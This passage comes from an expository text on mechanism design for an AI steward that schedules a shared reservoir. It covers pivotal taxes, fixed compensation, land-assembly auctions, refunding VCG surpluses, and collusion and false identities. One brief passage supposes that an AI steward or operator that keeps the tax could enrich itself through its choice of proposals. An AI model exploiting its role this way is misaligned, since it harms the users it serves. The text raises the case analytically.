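The users can't cover the shortfall themselves without undoing the mechanism. Suppose the four of them split the steward's 120 equally. If everyone is honest, Dev loses 60, receives 100 and pays 30, so he is 10 ahead. If he reports a loss of 99 instead, the total falls to 1 and the shortfall to 3. He still receives 100 but pays only 0.75, so he is 39.25 ahead. A fixed yearly fee wouldn't give him a reason to lie, but it would leave him worse off than under the status quo in a year without a worthwhile new schedule. Surpluses from pivotal taxes on other decisions wouldn't help much either if the users paying those taxes lacked the protection this subsidy is meant to provide.

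An outside sponsor, such as the steward's operator or a government, avoids these problems as long as the users don't expect to bear its costs. Reporting truthfully is still each person's best strategy, since the proof doesn't depend on where the money comes from. But the users can profit at the sponsor's expense if they exaggerate together. If all four add 10 to their reports, each receives 30 more and the sponsor pays another 120. They could also push through a harmful schedule and collect a subsidy for it.

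A sponsor would probably want some control over what it pays for. If it could refuse a schedule after seeing the bill, the users would have to consider how their reports affected its decision, and reporting truthfully might no longer be their best strategy. If the sponsor also benefits from the schedule, the value it places on the schedule is private information too, and it becomes a fifth party with its own reason to misreport.

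The subsidy isn't wasted, since it goes to the users, but raising it may be costly because taxes discourage some useful activity. If each unit of tax revenue costs the economy an extra third of a unit, raising 120 costs an extra 40, which is the entire gain from the new schedule. In general, the subsidy is $n-1$ times the gain, so an extra cost of $1/(n-1)$ per unit raised cancels the gain. That is a tenth of a unit with 11 users and a hundredth with 101.

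## Compensation set without the objector's own report

The steward can avoid the shortfall from paying reported losses by fixing everyone's payment before it asks anyone anything. Suppose it announces that if the new schedule goes ahead, Ana will pay 30, Ben 25 and Chloe 15, and Dev will receive the full 70. Each can accept or refuse. If anyone refuses, the old schedule continues and no money changes hands. Given their true values, all four accept, and they gain 20, 5, 5 and 10 respectively.

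Nothing Dev says can change the 70. If he claims a loss of 90 and refuses, he misses a gain of 10. If Chloe pretends the schedule harms her and refuses, nobody pays her to withdraw, and she misses a schedule worth 20 to her that would have cost her 15. In general, people have no reason to misreport if their own report can't change their payment. Their report affects only whether the schedule goes ahead, and they want it to go ahead exactly when their value plus their payment is above zero.

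The drawback is that some worthwhile schedules fail. If Dev's loss were 75, he would honestly refuse 70, and the four would miss a total gain of 25. Charging Ana 40 and paying Dev 80 would leave everyone better off, but the steward would have no way to know that.

### Why the payments have to be fixed

A more flexible rule might seem better, such as one that pays Dev more when Ana reports a larger gain. But Athanasiou and Valletta prove that flexibility of this kind never helps a rule that must be strategy-proof, voluntary and free of deficits. They assume that there are only two options and that people's values can be any number. The proof runs roughly as follows:

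1. As with the pivotal tax, once the others have reported, the rule can offer Dev only two payments, one for each decision. The difference between the two is his *price* for the new schedule, which is negative if the schedule brings him money. The schedule goes ahead only if it is worth at least that price to him.
2. If the old schedule continues, nobody pays or receives anything. Whatever the others report, Dev's loss could be too large for the rule's payment to cover, so he must be able to keep the old schedule. In that case nobody's payment can leave them below zero, and the payments can't add up to more than zero, so each must be exactly zero.
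3. One person's price can't rise because another's value does. Suppose Ben's price rose from 25 to 35 when Ana's value rose from 50 to 60. If the schedule were worth 30 to Ben, he would then refuse, and Ana would have to hide part of her gain to get it.
4. As values rise, prices therefore fall or stay the same. They can't fall forever, because they must add up to at least zero whenever the schedule goes ahead, or the steward would run a deficit. Each person's price thus has a floor, and the floors add up to at least zero.
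5. Now fix everyone's price at its floor, lowering some prices further if necessary so that they add up to exactly zero, and adopt the schedule whenever everyone accepts. Nobody ever pays more than under the original rule, and the schedule goes ahead in every case where it did before. Unless the original rule already worked this way, someone does better in at least one case, and nobody does worse in any.

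For example, suppose the steward offers Dev 60, and raises the offer to 70 if Ana reports a gain of at least 60. If Dev would lose 65, Ana could get the schedule approved by claiming 60 instead of her true 50. To deter this, the steward would have to charge her 60 in such cases instead of her usual 30. The steward would then collect 100 from the three who gain and pay Dev only 70. A fixed offer of 70 to Dev, with a fixed price of 30 for Ana, would leave both of them at least as well off in every case.

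In practice, people's values have limits, which allows some exceptions. *On public good provision mechanisms with dominant strategies and balanced budget* (Kuzmics and Steg, 2016) gives one in which a person has no veto but can't lose. Suppose the steward knows that Ana, Ben and Dev, now the only users, each value a schedule at between −10 and +30. The steward adopts the schedule if Ana's and Ben's reports add up to at least 40, charges each of them 40 minus the other's report, and gives Dev the money. If Ana reports 30 and Ben 20, she pays 20, he pays 10 and Dev receives 30. Dev receives at least 20 whenever the schedule is adopted and can lose at most 10 from it, so the steward needn't ask him for a report.

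Even so, Kuzmics and Steg prove that whatever the designer believes about people's values, some set of fixed payments produces at least as much expected welfare as any such rule. In one of their examples, a landowner wants to build on land zoned as forest. Under the best rule, the landowner pays a fixed fee, the neighbors divide it in fixed amounts, and the rezoning goes ahead only if everyone accepts.

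### Choosing the payments

Any set of payments other than zero favors some people over others and favors the status quo. Even if the new schedule were worth 10 to each of the four, Ana would refuse to pay 30 and the old schedule would continue. Plain unanimity, which uses no payments, is the only one of these rules that treats everyone alike. Athanasiou and Valletta show that it is also the only one whose result when everyone would gain a certain amount always differs from its result when everyone would lose that amount.

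They suggest that unequal payments could reflect entitlements that outsiders can check. For instance, a partner who has lent money to a firm might ask for repayment before the partners dissolve it. At the reservoir, a recorded water right might justify paying Dev.

An AI steward that keeps the veto can therefore use no money and accept the deadlock, or announce payments based on its own estimates of who gains and who loses. With fixed payments, an objector never profits from a false objection, nobody has to judge sincerity, and the steward needs no subsidy. Dev's honest refusal protects him fully, even when he refuses money on principle. The steward must still estimate Dev's loss, which resembles judging his objection, but a wrong estimate does him less harm than a wrong verdict on his sincerity would. If the steward wrongly puts his loss at 50 and offers him 55, he refuses and keeps what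 he has.

Even sensible payments often fail to win everyone's agreement. *Mechanism Design for Public Projects via Neural Networks* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) studies projects that cost money but that nobody dislikes. If each person's value is equally likely to be anything from zero to the full cost, splitting the cost equally gives the best chance that everyone will agree to pay. With four people, that chance is only 32%, although the project is worth its cost 96% of the time. As the group grows, the chance of agreement approaches 37%. For some other distributions of values, unequal shares work better, and the paper gives a procedure for finding the best ones.

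The steward could do much better if it knew the total gain, even without knowing how that gain divides among the users. Nakamura (2026), in *Information Requirements for Resolving Implementation Impossibilities*, gives a rule for this case. With $n$ people and a known total gain of $r$, each person receives the others' reported total minus a fixed amount:

$$t_i = \sum_{j \neq i} r_j - \frac{n-1}{n}\,r .$$

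At the reservoir, $r$ is 40, so the fixed amount is 30. Dev receives 100 − 30 = 70, while Ana pays 40, Ben 20 and Chloe 10. The payments balance and all four end up 10 ahead. The steward adopts the schedule if the reports add up to at least 30, so Dev is in effect offered 70, an amount that depends on the others' reports but not on his own.

If the steward knows only that the total is between 30 and 40, the same payments still leave nobody worse off and never require a subsidy, but some money may be left over. For example, if the total is 36, each user ends up 6 ahead and the steward has 12 left. Nakamura proves that the range can't be wider. If the total were 44, the steward would be 12 short, and if it were 20, the steward would wrongly keep the old schedule.

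The permitted range narrows as the group grows. Two landowners settling a boundary dispute only need to know their possible joint gain to within a factor of two, but a group of 100 would have to know it to within about 1%. A steward might know the total if the schedule saved a measured amount of water that had a market price, and only how the benefit was divided were private. But in most cases the steward would have to estimate the total from the individual gains and losses that it can't observe.

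### When a refusal brings a better offer

A fixed offer discourages insincere objections only if people expect it to stay fixed. Suppose Dev, who would lose 60, thinks the steward may respond to a refusal by raising its offer from 70 to 90. He ends up 10 ahead if he accepts now and 30 ahead if he refuses and the steward raises the offer, so refusing is worthwhile if he thinks the chance of a raise is greater than one in three. Ana, Ben and Chloe have a similar reason to refuse, in the hope of a lower price.

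A well-meaning steward has a strong reason to raise the offer after Dev refuses. Dev's loss might be 75, in which case a higher offer could still secure a gain of 25 for the group. But he would also refuse if he were bluffing. Announcing the higher offer in advance wouldn't help, because if Dev knows that 90 will follow a refusal, he has little reason to accept 70.

The steward could instead revise its offers using outside evidence, such as crop prices, and ignore refusals. But if the offers change from year to year, Dev may still turn down 70 this year in the hope of getting 90 next year. To prevent this, the steward would have to drop a refused schedule permanently, or for so long that waiting would cost Dev more than he could expect to gain. It would also have to avoid using his refusal to estimate what he would accept for other schedules, because an AI that learned from people's past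 choices would give them a reason to refuse.

Repeated bargaining seems to encourage tougher behavior. In *Contracts, Behavior, and the Land-assembly Problem*, a laboratory experiment in which a buyer needed land from two sellers, both sides acted more aggressively when they had several periods to bargain, and agreement took much longer. Everyone had complete information, so private values can't explain the delay. But delay cost the participants nothing, which may have made them more patient than people at a real reservoir would be.

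### Land assembly

Developers face the same problem when they need many adjoining plots and any owner can block the project by refusing to sell. Governments sometimes respond with *eminent domain*, the power to force a sale at an official estimate of the market price. The owner's claim doesn't set the price, but the owner also has no veto, and many owners value their land above the market price. People can also still try to influence the price by other means. In an experiment on forced sales, Winn and McCarter (2016) found that efforts to influence the official price used up some of the potential gain. More was lost when owners had to sell land they valued more than the buyer did.

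Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2010), in *A Second-Best Mechanism for Land Assembly*, proposed an auction that keeps the veto:

1. The government assigns each owner a fixed share of any sale price. The shares add up to one.
2. Each owner privately states the lowest price they would accept for their plot.
3. Developers bid for all the land together in a Vickrey auction, so the winner pays the second-highest bid.
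4. The sale goes ahead only if every owner's share of that payment covers their stated price.

An owner's stated price can stop a sale but can't increase what the owner receives from one, so the owner does best to state it honestly. Unlike the steward's fixed offer, this auction lets competition among buyers set the total sale price, and the designer fixes only how the owners divide it.

Whether a sale goes through depends heavily on the shares. Suppose two owners value their plots at 8 and 2, and the second-highest bid is 12. With equal shares, each would receive 6, so the first owner would refuse and the two would miss a gain of 2. With shares of four fifths and one fifth, they would receive 9.6 and 2.4, and both would accept. *Second-Best Mechanisms for Land Assembly and Hold-Out Problems* (Grossman, Pincus and colleagues, 2018) proves that, under some regularity conditions, no other strategy-proof,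 voluntary and self-financing mechanism produces more total welfare. It also shows that treating all owners alike requires equal shares. This requirement is less restrictive than in the reservoir case, where equal treatment rules out payments altogether, but it still blocks many sales when some plots are worth much more than others.

Kominers and Weyl (2010), in *Concordance among Holdouts*, accept weaker protection for owners in return for more sales. Their mechanism also divides the sale price by fixed shares, which the government might base on assessed land values. But the land is sold whenever the buyer's offer is at least the total of the owners' reported values, even if some owners would lose. The version that is strategy-proof for owners adds a pivotal tax on those whose reports change the outcome, and it identifies them by estimating each owner's value from the other owners' reports.

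For example, suppose ten owners have equal shares and nine of them report values totaling 900. The estimate for the tenth is 100. If she values her plot at 180 and the buyer offers 1,100, the sale goes ahead because the total value is only 1,080. She receives 110 and loses 70. She could stop the sale by reporting 201, but she would then pay a tax of 90, equal to the gain the others would miss.

The mechanism guarantees her the 100 implied by the other owners' reports, but not the 180 her plot is worth to her. In exchange, sales don't become rarer as the number of owners grows. Kominers and Weyl prove that if no owner's share is too large and values vary independently around the shares, the mechanism comes close to full efficiency in large groups.

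The method would be hard to apply at the reservoir. The steward could not estimate Dev's loss from the gains that Ana, Ben and Chloe report, so it would need another basis, comparable to a land assessment.

### Trading full compensation for efficiency in the laboratory

Grossman, Pincus and Shapiro (2016), in *Efficiency and Property Rights in Land Assembly*, tested several such rules on groups of nine people. Each participant owned a plot with a private value between 0 and 20, usually close to 10. A computer offered to buy all nine plots at an average price of about 180, twice their usual total value. The experimenters drew the owners' shares at random, so the shares often matched the plots' values poorly. Each session had 15 practice rounds and 10 paid rounds, one of which determined the participants' earnings.

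The table shows how much of the possible gain each rule captured. It also shows the losses of owners who received less than their plots were worth to them, as a percentage of the possible gain.

| Rule | Gain captured | Uncompensated losses |
|---|---|---|
| All nine must accept | 45% | 0% |
| Eight of nine must accept | 15% | 0% |
| Five of nine must accept | 98% | 7% |
| Owners receive their asking price plus an equal part of any surplus | 80% | 2% |
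| All nine must first opt in, then all must accept | 8% | 0% |
| All nine must first opt in, then five must accept | 42% | 1% |

Replacing the individual veto with a simple majority more than doubled the gain captured but left some losses uncompensated. Grossman and colleagues calculate that the veto would be the better rule only if a unit of uncompensated loss counted at least about eight times as much as a unit of gain. Drexl and Kleiner's theoretical result also favors majorities. In their model of a choice between a proposal and the status quo, majority voting maximizes total welfare within a class of plausible rules, even though payments are possible.

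Even perfectly truthful owners with the same values would have captured only 38% of the possible gain under the veto, so misunderstanding of the rule was not the main cause of its poor result. The figure for the eight-of-nine rule is less reliable. In simulations of 10,000 cases, truthful owners captured 79% under that rule, but they would have captured only 33% with the values that happened to arise in the experiment.

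Owners exaggerated, as theory predicts, when they were paid their asking prices. Asking prices were about 8 higher than under the other rules, and 58% of participants consistently asked for more than their plots were worth to them, compared with about 5% under those rules. Paying asking prices still captured 80% of the gain, probably because the offers were generous. Nine owners could each add 8 to an average value of 10 and ask for a total of 162, still below the average offer of 180. If Dev exaggerated his loss of 60 in the same proportion, he would ask for 108, more than the other three users stand to gain.

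The worst result came from letting people decide whether to take part. Adding this choice cut the gain captured from 45% to 8%, even though nobody could lose by opting in when all nine had to accept the sale. A few refusals are enough to cause such a drop in a group of nine, because even if each person opts in 90% of the time, all nine do so only 39% of the time.

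## What to do with the money the pivotal tax collects

Paying people the losses they report leaves the steward short of money, whereas the pivotal tax collects money that nobody can safely spend. At the reservoir it takes 10 from Ana, which cuts the group's total gain from 40 to 30. If the steward shared the 10 equally, each user would get 2.50 and the group would keep its full gain.

But once users expect a share, Ben can profit from a lie. Suppose he reports 0 instead of +30. The total falls to 10, so the steward still adopts the schedule. Ana now pays 40 because the others' reports add up to −40. Chloe pays 10, so the steward collects 50 and Ben's share rises from 2.50 to 12.50. Dev can gain even more by claiming a loss of 99. The total is then 1, so the schedule still goes ahead, but Ana, Ben and Chloe pay 49, 29 and 19. Dev's quarter of that money is 24.25, so exaggerating his objection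 is profitable again.

Returning each person's tax only to the other three doesn't help. Ben would then receive a third of what Ana and Chloe pay, and his lie would raise that from 3.33 to 16.67.

### Why no Groves mechanism always balances

Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont proved in 1979 that no rule can always make the best decision, always make honest reporting each person's best choice and always balance its budget. Only Groves mechanisms meet the first two requirements, so proving the result only requires showing that they can't always balance the budget. *Public-Good Provision with Macro Uncertainty about Preferences* (Hellwig, 2021) extends this result.

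Before any charges, Groves payments come to $(n-1)S$ if the schedule goes ahead with a reported total of $S$, and to zero if it doesn't. The mechanism may also charge each person an amount $h_i$ that depends only on the others' reports, $r_{-i}$. To balance the budget, these charges must always satisfy

$$\sum_i h_i(r_{-i}) = (n-1)\max(S, 0).$$

Suppose Ana and Dev are the only users. If Ana's report rises from 0 to 50, her own charge can't change, so only Dev's can. Dev's charge depends only on Ana's report, so it must change by the same amount whatever he reports. But the right-hand side rises by 50 if Dev reports 0 and doesn't rise if he reports −60, so no charges can fit both cases.

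A similar argument works for all four users. Suppose each reports either 0 or their true value, which gives 16 combinations. We add up each side of the equation over the eight combinations in which an even number of people report their true value, then subtract the sum over the other eight. The left-hand side cancels because each person's charge is the same whichever of the two reports they make. The right-hand side comes to 30. The budget must therefore be out of balance by at least 30/16, or 1.875, in at least one of the 16 cases.

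### Throwing the money away

Tideman and Tullock concluded that the money must be "wasted or given to nonvoters", but they thought this mattered little in large groups. When $N$ people choose how much of a public service to buy, each person's report changes the quantity only slightly. Tideman and Tullock estimated the tax on this change at about $1/N$ of the person's share of the cost, so all the taxes together come to roughly one person's share, which they put at $2,000 for the US federal budget. They recommended ignoring this sum because they considered it smaller than the cost of administering the process. They also thought that sharing the money equally would do little harm with more than about 100 voters.

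For yes-or-no decisions, Hellwig proves that as the group grows, the chance that anyone is pivotal and the average tax per person both fall to zero. But the total surplus can still be large. Suppose each person's value is equally likely to be anything from −100 to +100. With 100 people, someone is pivotal in about one decision in seven, and the steward collects an average of about 115 per decision, or 1.15 per person. With 10,000 people, someone is pivotal in about one decision in 70, and the average tax per person falls to 0.12. But the average total rises to about 1,150, because thousands of people are pivotal at once when the group is almost evenly split.

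In this example, the tax uses up about half of the group's average gain from being able to adopt good schedules, however large the group is. The surplus becomes negligible much faster if the average value is clearly above or below zero, because a large group then almost never comes close to a tie.

In *A Solution to the Public Good Provision Problem*, Fryxell objects that the pivotal tax can charge people even when nothing is produced, as when Dev pays 100 to keep the old schedule. Fryxell proposes a variant for governments that can tax. The variant's budget comes closer to balance as the population grows.

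### Refunds that the recipient can't influence

The steward can return some of the money if nobody's refund depends on their own report. Cavallo, in *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste*, gives each person an equal share of the smallest total tax that could arise, given what the others reported:

$$\text{refund}_i = \frac{1}{n}\,\min_{r_i}\, T(r_i, r_{-i}).$$

Here $T$ is the total tax, and the minimum is taken over every report that person $i$ could make. Telling the truth is still each person's best strategy. Each refund is at most $1/n$ of the tax the steward actually collects, so the steward never runs a deficit.

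Suppose the steward has one spare turn of water to give away, worth 10 to Ana, 8 to Ben, 5 to Chloe and 4 to Dev. The pivotal tax works here as a second-price auction, so Ana gets the water and pays 8. Each person's refund is a quarter of the second-highest report among the other three. Ana and Ben receive 1.25 each, and Chloe and Dev receive 2 each. The steward returns 6.50 and has 1.50 left over. In general, the leftover is $2/n$ times the difference between the second- and third-highest reports, so it shrinks toward zero as the group grows.

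Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, looked for refunds that return the largest possible share of the tax in the worst case. Hervé Moulin independently found the same solution for a simpler case. With one item and four bidders, each person receives $(2x-y)/7$, where $x$ and $y$ are the second- and third-highest reports among the others. This rule always returns at least 57% of the tax, while Cavallo's can return as little as 50%. In the water example, however, Guo and Conitzer's rule returns only 5 of the 8.

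These refunds work because the steward knows that each person values only their own turn of water. The original schedule, however, affects everyone. Whatever the other three report, a user could make a report that leaves nobody pivotal. If Ben reported +60, for example, the schedule would go ahead with or without any one person's report. The smallest tax is therefore zero for each user, and so are the refunds. Cavallo proves that when values have no limits, no refund is possible without breaking one of the mechanism's other guarantees.

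The steward can return more of the tax if it knows limits on how much people can gain or lose. Suppose it knows that Ana, Ben and Chloe can't lose from the schedule and can gain at most 50, 30 and 20 respectively. Whatever any one of them reported, the total tax would be at least 10, so each can safely receive 2.50. Dev still gets nothing, because nobody would be pivotal if he reported no loss. The remaining 2.50 has to leave the group.

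The economist Martin Bailey had earlier proposed giving each person $1/n$ of the tax that the steward would collect if that person were absent. In the water auction, this produces the same refunds as Cavallo's rule. But for the schedule, the tax would be 50 without Ana, 50 without Ben, 40 without Chloe and 0 without Dev, so the refunds would total 35, which is more than the 10 the steward has collected.

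### Guarantees for shared projects

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe are considering a canal that costs 90, which they would split equally. The canal is worth 90 to Ana and nothing to the others, and they build it if its total value is at least its cost. Ana is pivotal, so she pays a tax of 60, two thirds of the canal's value, on top of her share of the cost. Naroditskiy, Guo and colleagues note in *Redistribution of VCG Payments in Public Project Problems* that in such cases, with $n$ people, the tax can take up to $(n-1)/n$ of the total value.

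For three people, Naroditskiy and colleagues found a rule that always leaves the group at least two thirds of the value, which is the best possible guarantee. In the canal example, the rule collects 30 instead of 60. But if the canal were worth 90 to each of them, the rule would collect 90, while the pivotal tax would collect nothing because nobody would be pivotal. Guo, Markakis and colleagues (2012) prove in *Undominated Groves Mechanisms* that when people split the cost equally, any deficit-free Groves mechanism that collects less than the pivotal tax in some cases must collect more in others.

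Unequal cost shares can make refunds possible. In an example from Guo and colleagues, a project costs 100, and three people would pay 10, 40 and 50. The second person values the project at 10 and the third at 70. The first person can lose at most 10, and nothing they report can bring the total tax below 10. The steward can therefore refund the first person a third of that 10.

*Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (Guo, 2026) shows that the guaranteed share of the value can approach 100% as the group grows, which had been an open question since 2012. The ideal refund depends on how far the total falls short of the cost, but that total includes the recipient's own report. Guo's rule replaces the recipient's report with one drawn from the other people's reports and averages over the possible draws. It then estimates the error in that average the same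 way, estimates the error that remains, and so on, and adds a small charge to rule out a deficit. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the construction and the first proof.

The guarantee improves slowly as the group grows. Guo's formula gives no guarantee for groups smaller than about 10,000 people, and guarantees half the value only for groups of more than 100 trillion. An earlier rule of Guo's already guarantees half for groups of any size. The result is a mathematical advance, but it doesn't help the four users.

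### Balancing the budget exactly

The steward could balance the budget by leaving one user out of the decision and giving that person all the tax. Cavallo describes a method of this type by Boi Faltings. Nobody gains by lying, because the steward ignores the recipient's report. If the steward leaves out Ben, Chloe or Dev, it still adopts the new schedule. If it leaves out Ana, the other three reports add up to −10, so it keeps the old schedule, and Dev pays Ana 50. Choosing the person at random gives an average total gain of 30, the same as throwing Ana's 10 away. Dev also has a one-in-four chance of having no say.

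Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet published a different solution in 1979. Each person receives the *average* benefit their report brings the others, or pays the average harm, weighted by how likely the others are to hold each possible set of values. The others share the cost of each payment. A person's share of the others' payments doesn't depend on their own report, so it doesn't affect their incentives.

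Take the earlier example in which only Ana and Dev use the reservoir, and her gain and his loss are each equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If Ana reports a gain of $a$, the schedule goes ahead whenever Dev's loss is below $a$, which costs him $a^2/200$ on average. If Dev reports a loss of $c$, Ana's average gain is $(100^2-c^2)/200$. Ana pays Dev the sum of the two:

$$\frac{a^2}{200} + \frac{100^2-c^2}{200}.$$

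If her gain is 80 and his loss is 60, she pays him 64. She ends up 16 ahead and he ends up 4 ahead, so they share the full net gain of 20 and no money is left over.

However, Ana owes Dev money even when the schedule doesn't go ahead. If her gain is 0, she expects to pay him 33.3 and get nothing in return. Dev could pay her a fixed sum in advance to make her willing to take part, but if his loss is 100, he expects to receive only 16.7 and would refuse to pay more than that. This leaves a gap of 16.7, the same amount that a subsidy had to cover under the Groves payments.

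The method also depends on correct beliefs. Suppose Dev knows that Ana's gain is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 50, while the steward's formula still assumes a range up to 100. If his true loss is 20, his best report is 40. This lowers the payment he receives by 6, but it reduces his expected loss by 8 because the chance of the new schedule falls from 60% to 20%. Cavallo also warns that if the steward learns its beliefs from repeated use of the mechanism, people could misreport to influence them.

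Hellwig extends the method to cases where a common factor, such as a dry summer, shifts everyone's values. But the designer must still know how likely different values are. Hellwig proves that with more than two people, no single rule that treats everyone alike can always make the best decision, balance the budget and make honesty each person's best choice on average under every possible distribution of values.

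*Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity* (Odahara, 2026) instead relies on people being cautious. Suppose three people bid 9, 6 and 1 for an item, so the winner would normally pay 6. The operator publishes two payment rules before the bidding, and an event that nobody controls selects one afterward. Under the first rule, the winner pays 6 and the others receive 3 each. Under the second, nobody pays anything. Payments sum to zero under both rules, and each bidder's worst outcome is the same as in the ordinary auction, so people who judge only by the worst case have no new reason to lie. But if the second-highest bidder thinks the first rule might apply, they can bid 8 instead of 6 and hope to receive 4 instead of 3.

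The table compares what the different methods give up.

| Use of the money | Is truth the best report? | Does the budget balance? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send it outside the group | Always | No | The group loses all the tax |
| Share it equally | No | Yes | False reports can pay |
| Cavallo's refund | Always | Rarely | It returns nothing when values have no limits |
| Bailey's refund | Always | Rarely | The steward may have to add money |
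| Give it to an excluded user | Always | Yes | Some decisions are wrong |
| D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet | On average, if beliefs are correct | Yes | Some people expect to lose by taking part |
| Odahara's two rules | For people who judge by the worst case | Yes | Others may gain by lying |

### Who can safely receive the money

If an AI steward or operator keeps the tax, it profits from disagreement, and it could enrich itself through its choice of proposals while following every step of the mechanism honestly. A schedule worth 10 to each user would bring in nothing, because nobody would be pivotal. A schedule worth +60 to Ana and −19 to each of the other three users has a total gain of only 3, but Ana would pay a tax of 57. After the tax, the four users together would be 54 worse off than under the old schedule.

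Odahara notes that an operator whose accounts always balance has no direct financial stake in which payment rule applies. In a related case, Tideman and Tullock suggested giving the official who divides the cost of public services a pay cut equal to some multiple of the taxes, so that the official would try to match people's shares to what they wanted. They also barred the official from using a person's past reports to set that person's share, since people would otherwise misreport to lower it. An operator that lost money whenever the steward collected a tax would have a reason to avoid divisive schedules, but it might also avoid worthwhile ones, since it could always escape the penalty by proposing nothing.

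The safest recipient has no influence over proposals or reports, and the users don't care how much it receives. A local school would be a poor choice if the users' children go there, because Ben might understate his gain to raise money for it. Tideman and Tullock suggested that two communities could exchange their surpluses. This would work for two distant reservoirs, but not if someone owned land at both. Cavallo points out that a group without a trusted operator could publicly destroy the money instead.

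Even a distant recipient has a stake in how people report. When Ben reports 0 instead of +30, the tax rises from 10 to 50. Whoever receives the tax gains 40 and could afford to pay Ben to lie. If the users destroy the money, nobody has this reason to pay him.

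## Collusion and false identities

The pivotal tax does not deter people from coordinating their lies, though it deters them from lying alone. Suppose the reservoir has a fifth user, Eli, who would lose 10 from the new schedule. The gains still total 100 and the losses rise to 70, so the schedule would leave the five users 30 better off overall. If everyone is honest, the steward adopts it, Ana pays a tax of 20, and Dev and Eli bear their losses.

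Now Dev and Eli agree to claim losses of 200 each. The total falls to −300, so the old schedule continues. Without either man's report, the total would still be −100, so neither is pivotal and neither pays anything. Together they have blocked the new schedule, and the other three miss out on gains totaling 100.

The table shows where Dev and Eli end up, after any tax, if the others are honest.

| Dev reports | Eli reports | Decision | Dev's welfare | Eli's welfare |
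|---|---|---|---|---|
| −60 | −10 | New schedule | −60 | −10 |
| −200 | −10 | Status quo | −90 | 0 |
| −60 | −200 | Status quo | 0 | −40 |
| −200 | −200 | Status quo | 0 | 0 |

The rule is still strategy-proof, since neither man can gain by lying alone. But both are better off if they both lie than if they are both honest. Neither gains by breaking the deal. Dev still has to trust Eli, because Eli could break it at no cost to himself and leave Dev with a tax of 90.

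The supporters can collude too. If Ana, Ben and Chloe each report a gain of 300, the total is +500 and the schedule goes ahead, again without any tax. If Dev and Eli respond by claiming losses of 500 each, they block it but owe 400 each. Once both sides collude, the decision depends on which side is willing to exaggerate more.

### One person with several names

If Dev can register under a second name, he doesn't need Eli's help and doesn't have to trust anyone. By reporting a loss of 200 under each name, he blocks the schedule and pays nothing.

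Ausubel and Milgrom, in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, describe the same weakness in VCG auctions. A government is selling two radio licenses. One bidder would pay $2 billion for the pair but nothing for a single license. Two others would each pay $0.5 billion for one license, so they ought to lose. But if each of them bids $2 billion, they win a license each and pay nothing, because removing either bid would leave the total value to the other bidders unchanged at $2 billion. A single company that wanted both licenses could do the same by entering under two names. The trick fails if the first bidder would pay $1 billion for either license alone, since each of the other two would then owe $1 billion. The steward can't count on similar protection, because it must adopt the schedule for everyone or for no one.

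An objector can profit from using false names even when the losses reported under them add up to his true loss. Suppose Dev is the only objector and would lose 120 under the schedule. If he objects under his own name, he blocks the schedule and pays 100. If he registers six names that each report a loss of 20, he still blocks it but pays nothing, because no single name is pivotal.

The subsidized Groves payments are even more vulnerable to false identities. In the original example, every invented user could collect 40 from the sponsor by reporting no gain or loss. Under plain unanimity, Dev gains nothing from a second name because he already has a veto, but an outsider, such as the bottling company downstream, would gain a veto by using a false name.

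The steward can partly protect itself by accepting only one report for each recorded water right. It then has to check who people are, but not whether they are sincere. However, Dev could transfer half his land to his sister. Both would then be real users with real losses, and the steward would face ordinary collusion again.

### Why no choice of payments prevents collusion

Groups can exploit every Groves mechanism, so the steward can't solve the problem by replacing the pivotal tax with another Groves mechanism. Bennett and Conn proved this in the 1970s, as did Green and Laffont in *On Coalition Incentive Compatibility* (1979).

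The reason resembles the proof that no Groves mechanism always balances its budget. For Dev and Eli to be honest as a pair, the steward would have to treat them as one person and count the other users' total once in their joint payment. A Groves mechanism counts it twice, once for each of them, and also counts each man's report toward the other's payment. To correct for this, the charges on the two of them would have to satisfy

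$$h_{\text{Dev}} + h_{\text{Eli}} = \max(S, 0) + k,$$

where $S$ is the total of all the reports and $k$ depends only on what the other users report. Suppose the others report a total of 100, and Dev's claimed loss rises from 0 to 100. The right-hand side falls by 100 if Eli reports 0, but doesn't change if Eli reports −100. Dev's own charge can't respond to his report, so Eli's charge would have to make the whole adjustment. But Eli's charge can't depend on what Eli reports, so it can't fit both cases.

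Green and Laffont also proved that guarding against collusion by groups of only one particular size doesn't help. For example, no Groves mechanism is safe against groups of exactly three, even if the steward is willing to ignore pairs.

### Bribes and trust among conspirators

*Manipulation through Bribes* (Schummer, 2000) studies a simpler conspiracy, in which one person pays another to misreport. Under the pivotal tax, Dev could pay Eli 45 to claim a loss of 200 while Dev reports honestly. The schedule would then fail and Eli would owe a tax of 40, so Eli would gain 5 instead of losing 10, and Dev would lose 45 instead of 60. Bribes can also reduce a tax without changing the decision. If Eli reports +10 instead of −10, Ana's tax falls from 20 to zero, so she could pay him 5 and still save 15.

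Schummer calls a rule *bribe-proof* if it is strategy-proof and no such deal can ever benefit both parties. The other four report a total of 40, so Eli's report tips the decision at a loss of 40. If his true loss is 39, blocking the schedule leaves him only 1 worse off than accepting it, and Dev would gladly compensate him to save 60. A bribe-proof rule must therefore leave Dev's welfare unchanged when Eli tips the decision. The same holds for every pair, so nobody's welfare can depend on anyone else's report. Schummer proves that if people's values can vary freely enough, only a rule that ignores all reports is bribe-proof.

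Voting is also vulnerable to bribery. Under majority rule, the five users would adopt the schedule by three votes to two, but Dev could pay Chloe 25 to switch sides. That is more than the 20 she would gain from the schedule and less than the 60 he would lose.

Schummer calls this the designer's worst case because it assumes that the two parties trust each other and know each other's values. Suppose instead that Eli's loss is really 50, but Dev doesn't know this. Eli would block the schedule honestly and pay the tax of 40. By pretending that he would lose only 10, he can collect Dev's 45 for doing what he would have done anyway.

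The economist Jacques Crémer showed in 1996 how much this ignorance matters. As Schummer explains, Crémer required conspirators to coordinate through a private mechanism that gave them no reason to lie to one another. Under this requirement, some Groves mechanisms for decisions with two options resist collusion by any pair. None resists every group of three, but two members of the three can always profit by cheating on the arrangement. These results may not help the steward much, since neighbors at a reservoir could easily know more about each other's losses than the steward does.

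### Why a collusion-proof rule can only count votes

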